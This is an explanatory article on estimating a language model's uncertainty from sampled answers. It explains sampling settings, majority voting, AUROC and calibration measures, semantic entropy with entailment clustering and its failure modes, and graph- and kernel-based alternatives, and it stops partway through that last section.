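# Estimating a language model's uncertainty from alternative answers, and whether recursive self-critique makes its answers more reliable

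## Sampled answers and what makes a confidence score good

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. It usually picks each piece partly at random, so a user who asks the same question ten times may get ten answers, only some of which agree. Researchers have found two uses for that disagreement. They can treat widely varying answers as a sign that the answer the user receives is more likely to be wrong. They can also give the model its own alternative answers to judge, critique or revise, sometimes over several rounds. Both uses depend on how the answers are generated, and both need a standard for what counts as a good estimate of confidence.

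### From token probabilities to an answer

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

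Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, has a toy example from customer support. Four candidate tokens stand for looking up the order (score 2.5), escalating the case (1.35), asking for clarification (1.0) and denying the request (−1.0). At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

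Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling instead uses a pseudo-random number to choose a token, weighted by probability, so the order lookup comes up in about 64 of 100 draws and the denial in about 2. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again for the next token until the answer ends. A single early token can therefore change the rest of the answer. From here on, a *sample* is one complete answer drawn this way for a fixed prompt. The random seed determines the sequence of pseudo-random numbers, so a new seed generally gives a new draw.

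Temperature changes the probabilities before sampling. In the toy case, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the order lookup to 0.869, while a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.453 and quadruples the probability of a denial to 0.079. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives an equivalent method that is easier to do by hand, which is to raise each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescale the results so that they sum to one. At a temperature of 0.5 that means squaring, which favours whatever was already most probable. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually uses greedy decoding instead. Two other settings exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

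Sampling settings matter for estimating uncertainty because the spread of the samples depends on them as well as on the model. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation with Large Language Models* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) in effect treats a change of temperature as a change of language model. Ten samples at a temperature near zero will mostly agree even if the model's probabilities were split almost evenly between two answers, so their agreement is almost no evidence that the model is confident.

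Users cannot always control the sampling settings. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that temperature, top-p and top-k have no effect on the model. Token probabilities are not always available either. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers report an error message saying that reasoning models don't support them, although one developer still got some from GPT-5.1. A method that needs only the text of several answers is therefore more widely usable than one that needs token probabilities.

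### One answer and ten

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" as an example. Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on the protein KRAS when it has the G12C mutation. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes answers G12C, which is correct, and sometimes G12D, which is a different mutation.

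Suppose that the model produces G12C with probability 0.6 and G12D with probability 0.4 (invented figures). A user who asks once gets a fluent sentence that names one of them and doesn't show how likely the other was. If the user asks ten times, the answers will probably split about six to four. The chance that all ten samples name G12C is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, so ten matching answers would be good evidence that the split is less even than this. They would be much weaker evidence against a rare second answer, because a model that produced G12C 95% of the time would still give it in all ten samples in about 60% of trials.

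Could the user read the uncertainty off a single answer, if the token probabilities were available? Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole sequence:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

However, this is the probability of only one exact wording. "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" and "It is Edinburgh" give the same answer but split its probability, so each may look improbable even if the model produces no other city. Semantic entropy addresses this problem by measuring spread over meanings instead of wordings.

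Farquhar and colleagues call the sotorasib error a *confabulation*, a wrong answer that is arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They separate confabulations from cases in which a model is wrong every time, for example because its training data contained a common misconception or because it systematically reasons or generalizes badly. Such an answer is a *consistent error*. If the model named G12D in nearly every sample, ten samples would agree as closely as they would for a well-established fact, and drawing a hundred more would not reveal the error.

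Spread can also mislead in the other direction. If a model is asked for a prime number below 20, its samples may differ even though all of them are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the standard distinction between *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from the question itself (for instance, because it has several valid answers), and *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Counting disagreements does not tell the two apart, which is one reason most tests use questions with a single reference answer.

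### Choosing an answer and deciding how far to trust it

The simplest thing to do with ten samples is to return the most frequent answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced this majority vote for problems that a model solves by writing out its reasoning first. They drew 40 samples per question, discarded the reasoning, and kept the final answer with the most votes:

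$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. The much smaller UL2-20B went from 4.1% to 7.3%. These models are long out of date, but the reasoning behind the method still applies. Many lines of reasoning can lead to the correct answer, and faulty ones are less likely to agree with each other. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability of its solution, which gave PaLM-540B practically the same accuracy, 74.1%. The model had given nearly equal probabilities to all its solutions, so the weights carried little information about which were right.

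A vote picks an answer but doesn't show how much to rely on it, since the user sees the same output whether the winner got ten votes out of ten or only four. The obvious remedy is to report the winner's share of the votes as a confidence score, and *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp et al., 2026) defines the answer and the score separately for this reason. Del and colleagues break ties at random, so a vote between two samples is right on average exactly as often as a single sample. But the winner's share is 1 when the two samples agree and 0.5 when they don't, which gives some indication of which answers to doubt, though how reliable that indication is has to be measured.

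### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can be good in two ways. It can be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and it can match how often the answers are right, so that about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one:

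$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\left(s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\right)$$

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes AUROC in terms of a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, with a tie usually counted as half a win. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the confidence threshold for acceptance moves from high to low. The area under it equals the fraction of bets won.

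Two samples do carry information by this measure. Across three open reasoning models, Del and colleagues found that the vote share had an average AUROC of 0.71 in mathematics and 0.63 in the humanities with two samples, rising to 0.79 and 0.71 with eight.

Measures that depend on one threshold can hide a poor ranking. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compares scores for deciding which outputs can skip human review. The model's self-score had an AUROC of only 0.57, against 0.88 for a component trained to produce confidence scores. But at a threshold of 0.5, the self-score had a higher F1 (a common blend of precision and recall), 0.90 against 0.84, because it let nearly every output through.

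Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right: of the answers that carry a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) checks this by sorting $N$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, taking the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averaging the gaps by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

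The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both.

In an invented example, five answers have confidences of 0.9 (right), 0.8 (right), 0.7 (wrong), 0.6 (right) and 0.2 (wrong). Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so AUROC is 5/6. Halving every confidence, to 0.45, 0.4, 0.35, 0.3 and 0.1, keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC stays the same, but the calibration measures change. The table uses two bins for ECE, split at 0.5, and adds a third score that gives 0.6 to every answer.

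| Confidence score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.148 |
| Halved | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.257 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.240 |

The last row shows a weakness of ECE that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out. A score can reach a perfect ECE by giving every answer the overall accuracy as its confidence, but that doesn't help the user decide which answers to doubt. The Brier score is less prone to this weakness because it also measures how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins of equal width, the original and the halved confidences both get an ECE of 0.32, a coincidence that would be unlikely with a large test set instead of five answers.

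Researchers disagree about whether calibration or AUROC matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment, because users and automated systems act on the number itself. They also found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model releases and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Del and colleagues prefer AUROC for scores from sampling, since a vote share from five samples can take only a few values and nobody should expect it to be an exact probability. AUROC seems better for judging whether the spread of sampled answers contains information about error. Anyone with enough labelled questions can rescale a badly calibrated score while preserving its order, but that kind of rescaling can't fix a score that ranks wrong answers above right ones.

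### Declining the least certain questions

The practical use of a good ranking is selective answering, in which a system answers the questions it is most confident about and declines the rest. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and the accuracy-coverage curve plots accuracy on those questions against coverage. For the five invented answers, accuracy is 60% at full coverage, 75% after dropping the least confident answer, 67% after dropping two and 100% after dropping three. Accuracy dips to 67% because the second answer dropped is right, while the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.7 remains. With a useless score, the curve would be roughly flat on a large test set, because the system would drop right and wrong answers at the same rate.

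Halving the confidences doesn't change this curve, as long as the system declines a fixed fraction of questions. But if it answers whenever confidence exceeds 0.5, it answers four of the five questions before the halving and none afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues summarize the curve by the area under it, which they call AURAC. Unlike AUROC, AURAC depends heavily on how accurate the model was to begin with, so it is a poor basis for comparing scores across models.

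These measures make two questions about sampling testable. The first is whether disagreement among samples reveals errors. Confabulations should fall near the bottom of the confidence ranking, but consistent errors will be near the top, and how common they are limits how well any score based on disagreement can do. The second is whether showing the model its alternative answers helps it decide. A vote uses only the number of samples that gave each answer. A model that reads the samples might pick out the one sound derivation among ten, or it might follow the most popular mistake. To justify the extra computation, it has to beat a plain vote over the same samples.

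## Semantic entropy step by step

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. An outcome with probability $p$ has a surprise of $-\ln p$, which is zero for a certain outcome and grows as the outcome becomes less likely. Entropy is the average surprise:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero if a model always gives the same answer, and $\ln n$ if it gives $n$ different answers with equal probability. This makes it a natural measure of how much the answers vary, but we first have to decide which answers count as the same.

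*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which counts answers with the same meaning as one answer. The paper uses the capital of France to illustrate why this matters. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy stays the same, although the model now names the right city 90% of the time. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before calculating the entropy gives 0.33 nats.

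*Semantic entropy* is the entropy of the probability distribution over *semantic clusters*, which are groups of samples with the same meaning. To compute it, one draws several samples, clusters them by meaning (the difficult part), and calculates the entropy over the clusters.

### Clustering by entailment

Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, meaning that if either one is true, the other must be true as well. An *entailment model* makes this judgement. Theirs was DeBERTa-large, a language model much smaller than the ones that produced the answers, trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The algorithm is greedy, in that it places the answers one at a time and never moves them afterwards:

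1. Draw $M$ samples for the question, and put the first one in a cluster of its own.
2. Take the next sample and compare it with the first member of each existing cluster. Check whether the old answer entails the new one, and whether the new one entails the old.
3. If both checks succeed, add the sample to that cluster. If no cluster matches, start a new one.
4. Repeat until every sample has a cluster.

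Entailment must hold in both directions. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" entails "Sotorasib targets KRAS", but the reverse is false. If one direction were enough, the vaguer answer could be in the same cluster as both the G12C and G12D answers, and the score would no longer reflect the conflict between those two.

The entailment model also needs the question as input. "Paris" on its own isn't a statement, so it entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris." Kuhn and colleagues therefore attach the question to both answers before each comparison. Farquhar and colleagues instead used a general-purpose model, GPT-3.5, and prompted it with the question and both answers to judge whether the first answer semantically entails the second. They chose it because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

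Comparing each sample with only one member of each cluster saves work, but it assumes that equivalence is transitive: if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. This doesn't always hold in practice because entailment models are slightly lenient. Suppose a model matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If B comes first, A and C both join its cluster and the entropy is zero. If A comes first, B joins its cluster, but C doesn't match A and gets its own, so the same three answers have an entropy of 0.64 nats. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters can depend on the order, but found that most cases were clear enough for this not to matter much.

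They also checked the entailment model against human labels. It agreed on 92.7% of 300 samples from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and on about 95% of 300 from CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a supplied passage. These figures are for sensible answers. At a temperature of 1.5, many CoQA answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and the entailment model's accuracy on 100 hand-labelled cases fell to 61%.

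### Two estimators and a worked example

The clusters still need probabilities. The *probability-weighted* estimator adds up the model's probabilities for the sampled answers in each cluster and divides by the total over all samples:

$$P(C_k \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_k} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(s^{(j)} \mid x)}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_k P(C_k \mid x)\,\ln P(C_k \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $s^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th sample. The denominator is needed because ten samples cover only some of the strings the model could have produced, so their probabilities won't add up to one.

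The *discrete* estimator ignores token probabilities and uses the share of samples in each cluster:

$$\hat{P}(C_k \mid x) = \frac{|C_k|}{M}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{discrete}}(x) = -\sum_k \frac{|C_k|}{M}\,\ln\frac{|C_k|}{M}$$

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and samples ten answers, each worded differently. Seven name Canberra, two name Sydney and one names Melbourne. The table also gives each cluster an invented total probability.

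| Cluster | Samples | Share of samples | Summed probability | Share of probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 7 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| **Entropy (nats)** | | **0.80** | | **0.53** |

For the discrete estimator, the sum is $0.7 \times 0.357 + 0.2 \times 1.609 + 0.1 \times 2.303 \approx 0.80$. If every string counted separately, the entropy would be $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, the maximum for ten samples and the same as if the model had named ten different cities. The weighted estimator gives a lower value than the discrete one here because the model assigns higher probability to the wordings of the Canberra answers than to those of the others.

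Unlike the winner's vote share, entropy depends on how the minority answers divide. With Canberra at 70% of the votes, entropy is 0.61 nats if the other three samples agree with each other, 0.80 if they split two to one, and 0.94 if they all differ.

The weighted estimator's sum should include each distinct string only once, even if the model generates it several times. Sampling already produces probable strings more often, so adding a string's probability again for each repeat would double-count it.

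Kuhn and colleagues originally used a different formula, the average surprise per cluster:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \ln p(C_i \mid x)$$

Their estimator averages over clusters, so the single Melbourne answer counts as much as all seven Canberra answers together. They describe it as unbiased, which would be right for an average over samples, where Canberra counts seven times. With the sample shares from the table, the average over clusters is 1.42 nats instead of 0.80. Farquhar and colleagues, three of whom wrote the earlier paper, later reported that changing the estimator gave much better results. Both versions are still in circulation. The documentation page *lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy module* for LM-Polygraph, a software library for uncertainty estimation, lists the 2023 formula as "mean" and a later one as "direct". Results reported as "semantic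 entropy" may therefore come from different calculations.

Farquhar and colleagues originally used the discrete estimator as a workaround, because GPT-4 didn't expose its token probabilities when they ran their experiments. They found that it performed about as well as the weighted estimator. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) also reports a negligible difference, with average AUROCs of 0.612 for the discrete version and 0.610 for the weighted one across 18 combinations of models and datasets. Both numbers are low, mostly because of how the entailment model clustered the answers. The discrete version is also easy to implement. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024), the last step is a single call to a standard entropy function on the list of cluster frequencies.

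### Length normalization

The weighted estimator has another complication. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens has a probability of 0.59 and one of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.12. Brief answers would then dominate the cluster probabilities simply because they are brief. *Length normalization* replaces the sum of the log-probabilities with their average:

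$$\ln \bar{p}(s \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Both answers in the example now score 0.9.

The result is no longer a probability, as *MARS* (2024) points out. Seven answers that each score 0.9 add up to 6.3, and Farquhar and colleagues divide by the total partly to keep cluster "probabilities" from exceeding one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) similarly notes that the normalized values in its own score aren't the probabilities with which the model drew its samples. Mathematical results that require the two to match therefore don't apply.

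Both semantic entropy papers concede that length normalization has little theoretical justification, and *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes it as an ad hoc solution. Kuhn and colleagues interpret it as an assumption that longer answers are, on average, no more uncertain than shorter ones. This is sometimes roughly true, but if the correct answer is usually a word or two, as in TriviaQA, a long answer may be a sign that the model doesn't know.

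The evidence for length normalization is mixed as well. Kuhn and colleagues found that it had a large effect on CoQA, where answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA. *TokUR* (2025) tested it on scores for detecting faulty mathematical reasoning and found that it consistently lowered the AUROC of two of them. Solution length alone was a surprisingly good confidence score, with shorter solutions more likely to be right, so normalizing removed useful information. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) warns that careless normalization can also introduce a new bias. These last two studies mainly concern other scores, so the size of the effect may differ for semantic entropy. The discrete estimator avoids the issue and seems to lose almost nothing in accuracy, so it is the more sensible default.

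### How well it predicted errors

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models with up to 30 billion parameters. They drew ten samples per question and measured how well the entropy predicted whether the model's answer was correct. With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.828 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.802 for length-normalized entropy over strings. On CoQA the figures were 0.767 and 0.753. On TriviaQA, the ten samples fell into an average of 1.89 clusters when the model's answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The number of clusters alone gave an AUROC of 0.79.

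These gains over ordinary entropy are small, probably in part because the answers were short and left little room for different wordings. Bugs in the code probably also contributed. Farquhar and colleagues later wrote that tokenizer problems had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

The 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues was larger, and its main experiment used full sentences. It covered five datasets:

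- TriviaQA, with trivia questions
- SQuAD, with general knowledge questions based on Wikipedia
- BioASQ, with questions from the life sciences
- NQ-Open, with real queries to Google Search
- SVAMP, with elementary mathematical word problems

The six models were LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. There were 30 combinations of model and dataset, with 400 test questions per dataset. Some of the datasets come with passages to read, but the models had to answer from memory because they made too few mistakes to study when given the passages.

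For each question, the researchers took one answer at a temperature of 0.1 as the model's best attempt, and GPT-4 judged whether it matched the reference answer. They then drew ten samples at a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 50, and computed the entropy from those. High entropy therefore marks a question as risky but doesn't identify which of the ten samples are wrong.

| Score | Average AUROC over 30 combinations |
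|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

Naive entropy is the length-normalized entropy over strings. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when it judges a proposed answer, here with the sampled alternatives in the prompt. Embedding regression is a simple classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal state.

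The advantage was fairly stable, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Semantic entropy also needs no labelled answers, whereas embedding regression needs them for training and P(True) had up to 20 in its prompt. Embedding regression got worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets, as they usually do in practice.

These results come from 2023 models answering without search or other tools, so they don't show how large the advantage is for current systems. P(True) improved with model size in this study, and Farquhar and colleagues suggested that it might become more competitive for very capable models. They also consider their figures a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because the test counted every wrong answer, including errors the model makes consistently.

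Kuhn and colleagues got the best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5, a compromise between varied samples and accurate ones, while Farquhar and colleagues didn't find their results particularly sensitive to the sampling settings. Top-p and top-k may partly explain the difference, because they exclude the very unlikely tokens that make high-temperature answers incoherent.

### From sentences to biographies

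Mutual entailment is too strict for long texts. If two paragraphs agree on nine facts but only one of them includes a tenth, they go in separate clusters. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) applied mutual entailment to free-form responses to a simulated crisis. The inconsistency scores were all so high that they couldn't reveal differences between models or experiments, and a more lenient entailment check didn't solve the problem.

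Farquhar and colleagues got around this by scoring one claim at a time. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The researchers extracted 150 factual claims from the biographies, labelled them by hand and found 45 to be false. Regenerating each sentence and comparing the versions would have measured uncertainty about what to mention next rather than about the facts, because one version might be about the person's family and the next about their profession.

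So they worked backwards from each claim, using a language model to write six questions to which the claim could be the answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, in as few words as possible and with the preceding text of the biography as context. Each question's score was the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers plus the original claim, and the claim's score was the average over the six questions. Including the original claim helps catch cases where GPT-4 consistently gives a different answer from the one in the biography, or misunderstands what the question refers to. If more than half of the answers contained phrases such as "not available" or "unknown", the researchers set the entropy to its maximum.

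Farquhar and colleagues used DeBERTa for the entailment checks here, with a looser rule they call "non-defeating" entailment. Two answers counted as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. They adopted this rule because DeBERTa missed more true entailments than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did.

Semantic entropy beat two baselines on both AUROC and AURAC. One was a version of P(True) for single claims, and the other asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. Semantic entropy had the highest accuracy as long as the system kept more than 80% of the claims, but P(True) was narrowly ahead after the system had rejected the most doubtful 20%. Only 120 claims remain at that point, so one claim changes the accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and a narrow lead means little. The study shows that the approach can work on paragraphs, although it used a single model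 and a small set of people. According to Farquhar and colleagues, most of the procedure's errors came from the reconstructed questions, which sometimes missed the point of the claim.

### How clustering fails

Clustering can split answers that agree, which raises the entropy, or merge answers that conflict, which lowers it.

Farquhar and colleagues give an example of a bad split. They asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One of the samples they list gives the year 1998, and two give 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the samples form two clusters and the method wrongly flags a confabulation. Naive entropy was correctly low because the samples had almost the same wording. The semantic entropy formula uses only the sizes of the clusters, so a two-to-one split has an entropy of 0.64 nats whether the clusters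 differ in precision or name different decades.

Whether the year and the full date count as the same answer depends on the user's purpose. They probably do for someone writing a short history of British television, but they may not for a lawyer checking a contract. The entailment model has no information about that purpose unless the prompt mentions it.

The looser rule from the biography experiment would merge the BSkyB answers, but it can also merge answers that contradict each other. For example, "1998" is compatible with both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998". If "1998" comes first, the greedy algorithm compares each of the two dates only with "1998" and puts all three answers in one cluster.

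Extra detail can also split samples that give the same answer into different clusters. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) gives an example from asking a small model for the capital of Australia. Several samples correctly named Canberra but added invented history or statistics. The short answers didn't entail these additions, so the entropy came out near its maximum even though almost all the samples agreed on the city. The high score was appropriate for the confabulated additions but misleading about the answer itself. Pishehvar and colleagues fixed this by extracting a short final answer from each sample before clustering. With that change, discrete semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.871 on 250 GSM8K problems, using Google's Gemma-3 1B. Numerical answers are a favourable case, because it is easy to judge whether two numbers are equal.

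Giving the entailment model the question doesn't guarantee correct judgments either. When Pishehvar and colleagues put each answer in a template with the labels "Question" and "Answer", their version of DeBERTa found less entailment, even between almost identical answers. They attribute this to the template being unlike the sentence pairs the model had learned from. Leaving the question out can also cause errors, because some answers differ in meaning only in the context of the question. Farquhar and colleagues mention a case in which the system merged "brain" and "central nervous system" for a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames, although the correct answer is the brain. Wrongly merging answers is more dangerous than wrongly separating them, because it makes conflicting answers look like agreement.

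Both kinds of error are common enough to matter. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 merged pairs and found that 8% clearly should not have been merged. Hoche and colleagues tested the opposite failure on 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence about the capital of France. The entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1.

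Semantic entropy can still have a good AUROC despite many clustering errors, because AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. If the entailment model separates answers with the same meaning about equally often for easy and hard questions, every entropy rises but the ranking stays roughly the same. This may be why *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health* found semantic entropy informative even though clustering succeeded for only 30% of the questions.

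Hoche and colleagues show, however, that better clustering can improve semantic entropy considerably. They trained a sentence encoder to place two correct answers to the same question close together, and a correct and an incorrect one far apart. They then replaced the entailment model with this encoder and kept the entropy formula unchanged. The average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726 across their 18 combinations, which included three text models and three models that also process images. On TriviaQA it rose from 0.577 to 0.840. The encoder gave two wordings of "Madrid is the capital of France" as high a similarity as two correct sentences about Paris, so it seems to have learned equivalence rather than truth. Unlike the original method, it needs training answers labelled as right or wrong, but it transferred to datasets and models that weren't part of its training.

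The 0.610 doesn't contradict the 0.790 of Farquhar and colleagues, because the two experiments used different questions, models and ways of judging entailment. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment in their main experiment, while Hoche and colleagues used a standard entailment model for their baseline. Still, anyone who substitutes a cheaper entailment model can't assume that the published accuracy carries over. Farquhar and colleagues strongly recommend checking some real clusters by hand before using the method in production.

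## Other measures of agreement and how they compare

Semantic entropy treats two answers as either equivalent or different. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) illustrates this limitation with the question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?" The answers "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same nor completely different, but hard clustering must either group them together or separate them. A difference in precision then counts as much as a contradiction, as the BSkyB example showed. Semantic entropy also gives all the samples a single shared score, even if nine of them agree and the tenth is an outlier.

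Most alternatives start from the same samples but differ in how they compare them and in whether they score the question, a single answer or a single sentence.

### Degrees of similarity

Lin and colleagues give each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1. In their best version, this is the entailment model's probability that one answer entails the other, averaged over the two directions. The answers then form a graph, in which each answer is a node and the similarity $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between answers $i$ and $j$. An answer's *degree* is the sum of its links, including a link of 1 to itself. The simplest measure of uncertainty is the average dissimilarity over all pairs of the $m$ answers:

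$$U_{\mathrm{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}$$

Another measure estimates the number of distinct meanings from the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the graph's normalized Laplacian $L$:

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}, \qquad U_{\mathrm{EigV}} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max(0,\, 1-\lambda_k)$$

Here $W$ is the matrix of similarities and $D$ has the degrees on its diagonal. Each group of answers with strong links inside it and weak links to the rest contributes an eigenvalue near zero, which adds about one to the sum. If every similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the sum is the number of clusters. *Position* (2026) argues that uncertainty estimation for language models is a form of clustering, and describes graph measures as implicit clustering. A third measure, eccentricity, uses the eigenvectors of $L$ as coordinates, which places similar answers close together. It then measures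 how far the answers are from their average position.

Suppose a model gives three answers to the earlier question about when BSkyB launched its digital service. An idealized entailment model scores the similarity of two answers as 1 if each entails the other, 0.5 if only one entails the other, and 0 if neither does.

| Samples | Semantic entropy (nats) | Average dissimilarity | Eigenvalue sum |
|---|---|---|---|
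| "1998", "October 1998", "1 October 1998" | 1.10 | 0.33 | 1.50 |
| "1998", "1 October 1998", "3 March 1998" | 1.10 | 0.44 | 1.83 |
| "1988", "1998", "2001" | 1.10 | 0.67 | 3.00 |

Hard clustering produces three clusters in every row, so the entropy is always $\ln 3$. The graph measures assign much lower uncertainty to the three compatible answers than to the three conflicting years. The looser entailment rule from the biography experiment could give the middle row an entropy of zero. The graph measures avoid both extremes, but they give half credit for one-way entailment whether or not the extra precision matters to the user.

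In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the choice of similarity measure mattered more than the choice of graph measure. Besides entailment, they tried word overlap and the probability that two answers don't contradict each other. This last measure can fail badly on vague answers. Asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating, a model produced "a large flock of birds", "Soldiers returning from battle" and several other poor answers. Few of these contradict each other, so the eigenvalue sum was low when based on contradiction but high when based on entailment.

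Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, keep the degrees of similarity but return to entropy. A kernel is a table of similarities between all pairs of answers that meets a mathematical condition (it is positive semidefinite), so none of its eigenvalues is negative. After rescaling the table so that its diagonal adds up to one, the eigenvalues add up to one as well. They can therefore play the role of probabilities in the entropy formula, which gives the von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum physics:

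$$\mathrm{VNE}(K) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

The eigenvalues are roughly the shares of separate meanings after allowing for overlap. Dividing the similarities in the first row of the table by three gives a valid kernel with eigenvalues of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and an entropy of 0.87 nats. The second row gives 0.91 nats. The third gives 1.10, the same as its semantic entropy, because its answers don't overlap in meaning. Three equivalent answers would give zero.

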